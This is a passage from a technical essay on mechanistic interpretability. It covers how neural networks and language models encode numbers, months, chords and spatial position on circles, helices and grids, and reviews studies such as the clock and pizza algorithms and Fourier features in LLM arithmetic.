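sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

A clock face, with 12 hours spaced 30 degrees apart, shows why this works. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 7 is at 210 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. For 8 + 7, the first identity gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3, which is 15 modulo 12.

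One coordinate would not be enough to add numbers on this clock. The number 4 has the same cosine as 8, and 5 has the same cosine as 7. A network that received only the cosines could not distinguish 8 + 7 from 4 + 7, 8 + 5 or 4 + 5, although the answers are 3, 11, 1 and 9. A network that received only the sines would have the same problem with other pairs of numbers.

The network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle of 113 numbers, however, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A number next to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next whole number scores −1.97.

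Nanda and colleagues found the terms of the identities inside the network. For frequency 14, for example, one signal was approximately 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb. The network computes its final scores from ten such signals, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only these ten halved its loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing them raised the loss above that of a network that gives every answer the same probability. This is strong evidence that the network calculates with both coordinates of each circle.

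The vectors for the input numbers also contained a sixth frequency, which the rest of the network hardly used, so even in this network, finding a circle in the vectors did not show that the network calculated with it.

### A second algorithm on the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that two networks can place numbers on circles and still add them differently. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do. In a second version they fixed the attention weights, which prevented this multiplication, and the network learned what they call the pizza algorithm.

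The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

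Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the usual position of the answer. Midpoints at 45 and 225 degrees both give 90 degrees, because 450 degrees is a full turn plus 90. The network can approximate this doubling without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the answers are 0 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre, where a little noise can change the answer.

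This weakness helps distinguish the algorithms. In the clock algorithm, the correct answer's score does not depend on the difference between a and b. In the pizza algorithm, it is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured how small changes to each input number's vector affected the scores. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two vectors, so changes to either should have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the network with ordinary attention.

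The fixed-attention network had six circles. Three of them alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy. The other three placed pairs that were nearly opposite on the first three close together, which should have compensated for the first set's weakness on those pairs. But alone they gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy, and they contributed little to the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were useful early in training and remained visible after the network had largely stopped using them.

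Many networks learned the task without circles. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular representations, and the proportion was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract algorithm behind these varied solutions. Even if there is one, a researcher cannot tell from a circle in a plot which concrete calculation a network performs.

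### Periodic components in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic structure in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7 per cent of new problems correctly. The task does not obviously require circles, because ordinary addition does not wrap around. A language model could instead place numbers along a line and add distances.

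The team measured how much each part of the model raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, then split these effects into Fourier components, which are waves of different periods. For "Put together 15 and 93", long waves favoured numbers around 108. Short waves favoured numbers with the right remainder, with a period of 2 picking out even numbers and a period of 10 picking out numbers that end in 8. Across the test problems, the prominent short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer, much like the five circles in the small transformer.

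Removing the long waves throughout the model reduced its accuracy to 6 per cent, and removing the short ones reduced it to 27 per cent. Its mistakes also fitted the explanation. Without long waves from the MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves from the attention heads, it usually missed by less than 6.

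A copy of the model trained on addition without first learning from ordinary text had no prominent short waves. It still reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, but many of its mistakes were off by one. Periodic components therefore seem to make addition more precise without being essential to it. But these experiments filtered whole waves, so they do not show how the model combines the two input numbers.

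### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined that step in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they model the activation vector for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted by regression. The list in brackets has nine entries, one that grows steadily with the number and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. With a single period this would be an ordinary helix, and they call the full version a generalised helix. The number 63, for example, is at position 1 on the circle with period 2, position 3 on those with periods 5 and 10, and position 63 on the one with period 100.

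For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 has only two points, because its sine is always zero and its cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A single feature labelled "even" therefore describes it completely. The circle with period 10 has ten points, one for each final digit, and a short list of labels could name them all. Only the circle with period 100 has so many closely spaced points that a list would be unwieldy.

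To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with their fitted vector for the right one. They measured how much this raised the correct answer's score. For comparison, they also inserted the actual vector, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the actual vector. A figure above 100 means the replacement raised the score more than the actual vector did.

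| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix did better than nine principal components. The circles alone did almost as well, so the linear term contributes little. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no useful effect, which shows that the formula does not fit just any data. The helix was less successful for multiplication, division and solving equations, where GPT-J probably uses additional structure.

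They also checked whether the circle with period 100 is continuous. They fitted it without the numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. Each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication that would produce the new helix. They acknowledge that a model might use another method, such as the pizza algorithm, at this step. Their evidence for the clock algorithm therefore comes from the calculation's inputs and outputs. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer.

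GPT-J's errors are consistent with a code made of circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. Adding or subtracting 10 does not change a number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and moves it only 36 degrees on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the final digits required a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry the ten. They think the errors come from how the later layers read the helix. *The Shape of Addition* does find a role for carrying in sums of more than two numbers. It describes a continuous carry signal and attributes errors to noise that disrupts the signal's conversion into discrete digits.

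A model might use circles because a line is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add numbers by adding their positions on it. In a preliminary test on sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not use the clock algorithm, which would start at August and turn half a circle to arrive at February, although months and weekdays seem well suited to that method.

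The model answered every month question correctly if the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of those that went past December. It showed the same pattern with weekdays and hours. This was an early clue that the model was not calculating on a circle, where passing December should be no harder than passing any other month.

The team searched for small subspaces, of up to 16 dimensions, that carried the starting month, the number of months to add or the result. A subspace counted as carrying the starting month, for example, if copying its contents from one prompt to another changed the answer as a different starting month would. At the last token, they could reliably change the two inputs just before the MLP in layer 18 and the result just after it, so the addition seems to happen there. But they could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays for the answer at the last token until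 around layers 22 to 25. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues moved points around carries the starting day into the model, but the addition does not seem to happen on that circle.

The strongest evidence for ordinary addition comes from copying the result between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. This worked at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when copied, so the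 model had not yet reduced them to months.

The same experiment showed where many of the model's mistakes occurred. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its result into an addition problem can reveal the correct sum, 30. The correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of these interventions across the month questions that the model answered wrongly. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

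### The circles and neurons behind the sum

The team trained probes, using only addition problems, for the sine and cosine of the sum at many periods. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which would explain why the model sometimes answers 114. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a post on a personal website, reports reproducing the six probes with separate code. The replication confirms that the signals are present but doesn't show that the model uses them.

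Feucht and colleagues used steering to test whether the model calculates with these circles. In questions about months, they moved the activation vector to the position of a different sum on each relevant circle. On average, the model's answers shifted to the month for the new sum, although the probes had not been trained on questions about months. But the team had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering largely failed for "three months after January" but worked for most target months with "seven months after January".

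Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the same team, takes this as proof that the model computes with the circles, though it acknowledges the magnification in a footnote and calls the account incomplete. Strong enough steering can change an answer even if the model normally relies on other signals as well, so steering without magnification would have been more convincing.

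The evidence from individual neurons does not depend on magnification. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, write strongly to the subspace that carries the result of an addition. The table gives the model's accuracy when the team switched off these neurons and when they switched off all the others in that MLP layer. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers questions that add up to one full cycle.

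| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons switched off | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

These few neurons clearly account for much of the performance on all four tasks, but not all of it, since accuracy stays well above chance without them.

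Each of the 28 neurons has a periodic response to the sum and contributes to the circle with the same period. On the circle with period 5, six neurons each contribute an arrow whose length depends on their activity. The arrows add up to a single arrow that points roughly at the sum's remainder after division by 5. For "four hours after 18:00", it points to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2. The population vector in the motor cortex uses the same arithmetic.

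Llama's MLP neurons also multiply two signals, as the clock algorithm requires. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons took one signal mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. This multiplication is a plausible source of the products that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J, whose neurons do not multiply in this way. In plain addition problems, however, both signals mixed both numbers, so the split does not explain every case.

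Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two made the model more likely to answer with a neighbouring month. Here a single direction with a simple label helps by itself to produce the right answer, although the rest of the calculation uses circles.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. The weekday numbering is also puzzling, because copying results between tasks worked best when Monday was numbered 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. The study tested one model, and only on questions that involve adding.

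### What a causal test has to show

Deleting the plane that contains a circle can show that a network depends on the information in it, but this removes both coordinates at once. Moving a point to another number's position, as the steering in Llama did, also changes both. Either intervention could therefore affect a network that uses only one coordinate.

Researchers could test whether a network uses the whole circle or only one coordinate by changing one coordinate at a time. In the sum 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock, suppose they replace the cosine of 8 with the cosine of 2 and leave the sine alone. This moves the point to 300 degrees, the position of 10. A network that uses the whole circle should then output 5, because 10 + 7 is 17. One that uses only the sine should still output 3, and one that uses only the cosine should give the same output as it does for 2 + 7.

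The change should also keep the point at a natural distance from the centre and work from any starting number. If the network calculates with the whole circle, the same rotation should add three to 1, 5 or 8. If the rotation works for only some numbers, the network may instead have a separate rule for each number.

Passing these tests would not show how the network calculates, because the clock and pizza algorithms both use the whole circle and predict the same answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the network does worse on pairs from opposite sides of the circle, or trace the multiplication through the weights as Nanda and colleagues did. The researcher also has to test the network at the point where the calculation happens. For example, Llama has a circle of months at the word "August", but by the time it adds six, it is using the number 8 on other circles.

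## Why continuous quantities end up on curves

A language model may arrange the months in a loop because it calculates with the loop, or only because of how people write about months. If the writing alone is enough, the loop should also appear in a model that does no calculation. Karkada and colleagues looked for it in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm such as word2vec assigns to words based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Embeddings have no later layers that could use a loop, but the months still formed one, and the years formed an open, rippled curve.

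### From word counts to coordinates

Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. For words i and j they then computed

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The result is zero for words that meet only as often as chance predicts and positive for words that meet more often.

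Training adjusts the embeddings until the dot product of any two is close to the corresponding entry of this matrix. The match is imperfect because embeddings usually have far fewer than 25,000 dimensions. The best approximation keeps the main eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is simply rescaled by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, when multiplied by the matrix. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding. Word i's coordinate is the i-th number in the list multiplied by √|λ|, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues affect the shape most. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix, the arrangement of the months depends only on the 12 × 12 block of entries for pairs of months.

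The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and February have the same entry as July and August, or December and January. C(d) denotes the entry at a gap of d months. This symmetry makes the block a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors have roughly the same form, since they depend only on the angle between two detectors.

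The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Take a wave that completes n cycles a year, with the value cos θj in month j, where θ is n × 30 degrees. When the matrix multiplies this wave, the result for month i includes the months d places ahead and d places behind, both with weight C(d). Together they contribute

C(d) [cos θ(i + d) + cos θ(i − d)] = 2C(d) cos θd · cos θi.

Every such term is a multiple of cos θi, so the wave keeps its shape and changes only in height. Adding up the gaps gives the eigenvalue:

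λₙ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + … + 2C(5) cos 5θ + C(6) cos 6θ.

The last term has no factor of 2 because six months ahead and six months behind are the same month. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue. Each harmonic n from 1 to 5 therefore places the months around a circle of radius √(λₙ/6) in its own plane.

### Twelve months and their harmonics

Suppose the entry halves with every extra month between two names. C(d) is then ½ᵈ, plus a usually much smaller amount for reaching the month the other way round the year. In general, if the entry shrinks by a factor q per month, the sum for the eigenvalue comes to

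λₙ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos θ + q²).

For q = ½ this gives the following values. The last column leaves out the constant eigenvector (n = 0), which shifts all the months equally and so does not affect their arrangement.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius relative to the first circle | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 13% |
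| 4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.29 (one dimension) | 4% |

The slowest wave is the largest, so a plot of the first two principal components shows the months in order around a circle. The third component comes from the second harmonic, which rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle shape. This explains why Mistral's circle of months rises and falls along a third dimension. The remaining harmonics add finer ripples.

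The circle becomes more dominant if the entries shrink more slowly with the gap between months. When they shrink by only a fifth per month, the first harmonic accounts for 59 per cent of the variance. But if months had no tendency to occur near their neighbours, all the eigenvalues would be equal and every month would be equally far from every other, so twelve separate labels would describe the months completely.

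This is compatible with the explanation by Gurnee and colleagues, who attributed ripples to a limited number of dimensions. In the present account, the pattern of similarities comes from the text, and the limit on dimensions only determines how many harmonics remain.

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the real month counts well, except where a month is paired with itself. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The gap between two months predicted the entries of the matrix with an R² of 0.87. The first two eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. Perfect symmetry would make the eigenvalues within each pair equal. The average of the first pair is 2.3 times that of the second, compared with 1.95 times in the example.

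The word "may" caused trouble in both studies because it is usually a verb. In the smaller sample, it occurred about six times as often as the other month names. When Storan and colleagues kept only the uses that looked like dates, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions of the months rose from 0.90 to 0.96. With shuffled month names, the similarity was 0.35.

The language model Gemma 2 2B can use context to resolve this ambiguity. When the prompt was only the word "May", the model's representation of it was off the circle in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The derivation applies to fixed word embeddings, which cannot adapt to context, so it covers only part of what happens in a language model. It also assumes that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text.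 Karkada and colleagues could still predict the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes.

### Years and the ends of a range

In a series of years from 1700 to 2020, the first and last years each have only one neighbour. Each row of the matrix is still the previous row shifted by one place, but entries drop off the end instead of wrapping round. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for an exponential kernel, the eigenvectors are still waves but no longer complete whole numbers of cycles. Each wavelength now has only a sine or a cosine instead of an equally strong pair, so the years do not form a circle. The slowest wave rises through most of the range, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting them against each other gives a horseshoe.

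A linear probe can still read the date, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Suppose the excess co-occurrence of two years falls by 63 per cent as the gap between them grows from zero to half the range. The slowest wave then rises through the middle 77 per cent of the range and turns back near the ends. According to the formulas, a probe that uses only this wave predicts the year with an R² of 0.95, and adding the next sine wave raises this to 0.99. As with Haiku's character count, an accurate linear probe is not evidence that a single direction represents the year. When Karkada and colleagues tested such probes on the years from 1900 to 2020, the error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components, until there were as many components as training examples and the probes began to overfit.

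Some representations depart from the theory. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years do not follow the pattern of other years. In Gemma 2 2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. Modell and colleagues found that recent years lie much farther apart than earlier ones in GPT-2. Translation symmetry can therefore hold only approximately there, since perfect symmetry would make the squared distance between neighbouring years always 2C(0) − 2C(1).

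The same reasoning applies to maps. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The main eigenvectors varied slowly across the country and resembled those of word embeddings and Gemma's activations.

### Removing the months' contact with one another

The loop of months can survive without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues removed that data by setting every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, as though months occurred together only by chance. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the original entries.

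The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January are therefore similar in the words they occur with, even if they never occur together. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. The probability of word i at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

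where tᵢ is the word's own season and g is a bump that peaks at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between their seasons. The symmetry that the first derivation had to assume now follows from the model.

The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 such words, the seasonal pattern fills a million entries of the matrix, and only 144 of them have a month for both row and column. Setting those 144 to zero barely affects the main eigenvectors. This result depends on limiting the embedding's dimensions, because an embedding large enough to reproduce the altered matrix exactly would also reproduce the zeros.

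A smaller version of the experiment used only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero. The months still formed a circle, but they did not come out in order when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. These tests directly support the seasonal explanation, at least for word embeddings. A model can place January, February and March side by side even if no text lists them in sequence.

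### Chords and other symmetries

The derivation for the months uses one kind of symmetry, moving every month along by one. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended it to any group, meaning a set of transformations that contains the reverse of each one and the combination of any two. If the transformations leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the coordinates of the embedding are entries of the group's irreducible representations, which are ways of writing each transformation as a matrix that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks. The earlier result is a special case, because the blocks for the months are rotations of a plane, whose entries are sines and cosines.

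Storan and colleagues' main new example is the 24 major and minor chords. Transposition moves a chord up or down in pitch. Inversion turns its intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor chords. Unlike with shifts of the calendar, the order of these two operations affects the result. Storan and colleagues extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted which ones occurred close together. A matrix with both symmetries has only 19 separate values instead of 300, yet it explained 82 per cent of the variance in the matrix of actual counts. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

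The theory predicts circles of major chords and circles of minor chords in the same planes. A major chord m semitones above C lies at an angle of 30hm + φ degrees and the corresponding minor chord at 30hm − φ, where h is the number of the harmonic and φ depends on the music. In the strongest plane h was 5, so moving up a semitone rotated a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it rotated a chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane contains the circle of fifths.

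The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes it was 0.94 and 0.80. Storan and colleagues estimated the prediction's free values from the same matrix and rotated the prediction to fit, so it is not independent of the data. A symmetry-based model fitted to only 12 chorales predicted the embeddings of other chorales with a similarity of 0.89. The unsimplified matrix needed about 50 chorales to do as well. The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, in a layer the team selected because it showed this structure clearly.

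The chords show that the largest harmonic need not be the slowest. Which harmonic is largest depends on the data, and in tonal music the chords that appear most often with a given chord are usually a fifth away from it rather than a semitone.

Storan and colleagues also re-examined 188 stars and constellations that other researchers had found arranged on a sphere in language models. In five of seven models, they found both the sphere and faster waves over its surface, the two-dimensional counterpart of ripples. Four stargazing guides, totaling 131,000 words, gave a much noisier version of the sphere, while the much larger Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky. The results are consistent with the sphere originating in text statistics, but the proofs apply only to word embeddings, and the team did not have the models' training text to check.

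### Grid-like units in networks that navigate

Position in a room is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether the pattern comes from the task or the training data. Besides place cells, mammals have grid cells, discovered in 2005. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Adding three waves that run at 60 degrees to one another gives such a lattice, so a grid cell resembles a combination of harmonics in two dimensions. Grid cells come in modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but different positions.

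Neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step, to do this from velocity signals. They reported units with grid-like and band-like patterns in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), although many of the grids were square. Banino and colleagues found a similar result in a larger network at about the same time. These findings suggested that the task itself produces grids.

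*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, but few networks had even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid pattern. Whether grids formed depended on how the network had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates, or the activity of simulated place cells with ordinary Gaussian bumps, did not learn grids. Grids appeared when each place cell had a particular kind of bump with a ring of inhibition around it. The width of that bump also set the spacing of the grid. Almost every network learned a single grid module, whereas animals have several.

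The same Fourier analysis as for the months explains this. In Gaussian place cells, the slowest waves are the strongest. Subtracting a wider bump removes those and leaves waves of roughly one wavelength, running in all directions. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that units whose activity cannot be negative then favour combinations of three waves at 60 degrees. They had already answered the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), writing that grids appear robustly in exactly the conditions where their theory predicts them.

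*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) replied that this is a theory of the training targets, not of path integration. Simple networks that receive no velocity signal can also develop grids when trained to reproduce the same targets. A later model in *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) supports this point. Replacing its special targets with Gaussian ones removed the hexagonal pattern without affecting path integration. Removing the velocity input ruined path integration, but the grids remained. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) tracks its position without grid cells.

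These results refute the claim that path integration alone is enough to produce grids, but the task is still relevant. In their review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that targets and other coding objectives alone produce two groups of hexagonal lattices, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in a real module.

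Shifted copies of one lattice encode position poorly, because the whole module responds identically at places one lattice period apart, but they are useful for updating position. When the animal takes a step north, activity moves from the current cell to the one whose lattice is shifted a step north. The same rule works everywhere, much as one weight pattern works for all the curve detectors. On this account, the coding objective explains why the lattices are hexagonal, and the need to update position explains why the cells share one lattice at different shifts.

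Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks learn grids robustly when they have to path-integrate, encode position and keep their activity low and non-negative. The exact conditions are still uncertain. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that develops both grid and place cells without an explicit motion signal if consecutive observations change smoothly, but its grid cells disappear under some changes to the architecture.

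### From origin to use

A network may not use a pattern for a task even if the pattern emerges while it learns that task. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network of 4,096 units to path-integrate in three environments, using targets of the kind that produce grids. Removing the most grid-like units did about as much harm as removing random ones. A set of 604 units, most with band-like patterns, jointly represented position on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Removing 200 of these broke up the torus and almost completely destroyed path integration. Of the 604, 56 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

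Dorrell and Whittington describe a likely reason. Networks of this kind split path integration into two one-dimensional problems and track each with band-like cells. They then build grids from the bands because the training targets reward grids. Animals seem to differ, since selectively disrupting grid cells in mice impairs path integration.

Word embeddings on their own contain a loop of months, even though they have no later layers that could compute with it. Finding the same loop in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it.

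An arrangement's origin in the text doesn't rule out that the model uses it, because later layers can learn to do so. Mistral and GPT-2 probably inherit their circles of weekdays from text in much the same way, but only Mistral uses its circle to answer weekday questions. Karkada and colleagues expect models to use the geometry they trace to word counts.

Some curves need a different explanation. In the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, the training pairs were chosen at random, so how often two numbers appeared together did not depend on the difference between them. Those circles must come from the task of producing the right sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a mixed case. No word in the text states the count, so the model has to compute it before placing it on a curve.

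The derivation also leaves open the choice between features and curves. Co-occurrence fixes the distances between the months, but many different sets of tuning curves give the same distances. Word counts can therefore explain why the months lie on a loop, but they don't determine which directions along it the network's units or a sparse autoencoder's atoms will pick out.

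## When a periodic pattern is visible but not usable

Training on text can leave a periodic pattern in a network without producing a code the network can use. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Convergent Evolution* with the numbers from 0 to 999. Llama 3's tokenizer gives each of these numbers its own token, so each has a single embedding, the vector a model looks up for that token. The team treated the embeddings, in numerical order, as a signal and measured its power at every frequency. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including transformers, other types of language model and older word embeddings.

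The spikes appeared even without a model, when the team replaced each embedding with the number's frequency in the training text, probably because people write round numbers and multiples of 5 more often than others. But we can't infer much about a number's last digit from its frequency. For example, if we know only that a number is rare, we can't tell whether it ends in 3 or 7.

### The same spikes with and without the last digit

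To test whether the embeddings contain the last digit in a readable form, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder of a number n after division by T. With T = 10, this is the last digit. They tested each probe on numbers it had not seen and scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

The team trained several models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On the transformer, the probe for the last digit had a kappa of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction, so it was right about 87 per cent of the time. On an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, the probe scored at chance, although the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

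Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes "spectral convergence" and the rarer case in which a linear probe can separate the remainders "geometric convergence."

The comparison slightly favours the transformer, which used the Muon optimizer while the LSTM used the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer's kappa was 72. The LSTM also had 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with the transformer's 189 million. But an LSTM with 4 layers did no worse than the one with 12, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the LSTM's near-zero score.

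### What a spike guarantees

Suppose we sort N numbers into T classes by their remainders. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of the class with remainder r, μ the average of all the embeddings, and Φ the total power at period T and its harmonics. Fu and colleagues prove that

Φ / N = (1/T) Σ ‖μᵣ − μ‖², summed over the classes.

The power therefore measures how far apart the class averages are. If it is zero, the averages coincide and the team's logistic regression probe cannot learn to separate the classes. If it is large, the classes may still overlap because their members are widely spread. The theorem shows that, however large the power is, there are embeddings with that much power on which every linear classifier does barely better than chance.

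The proof uses embeddings with a single dimension,

e(n) = Ar + Bm,

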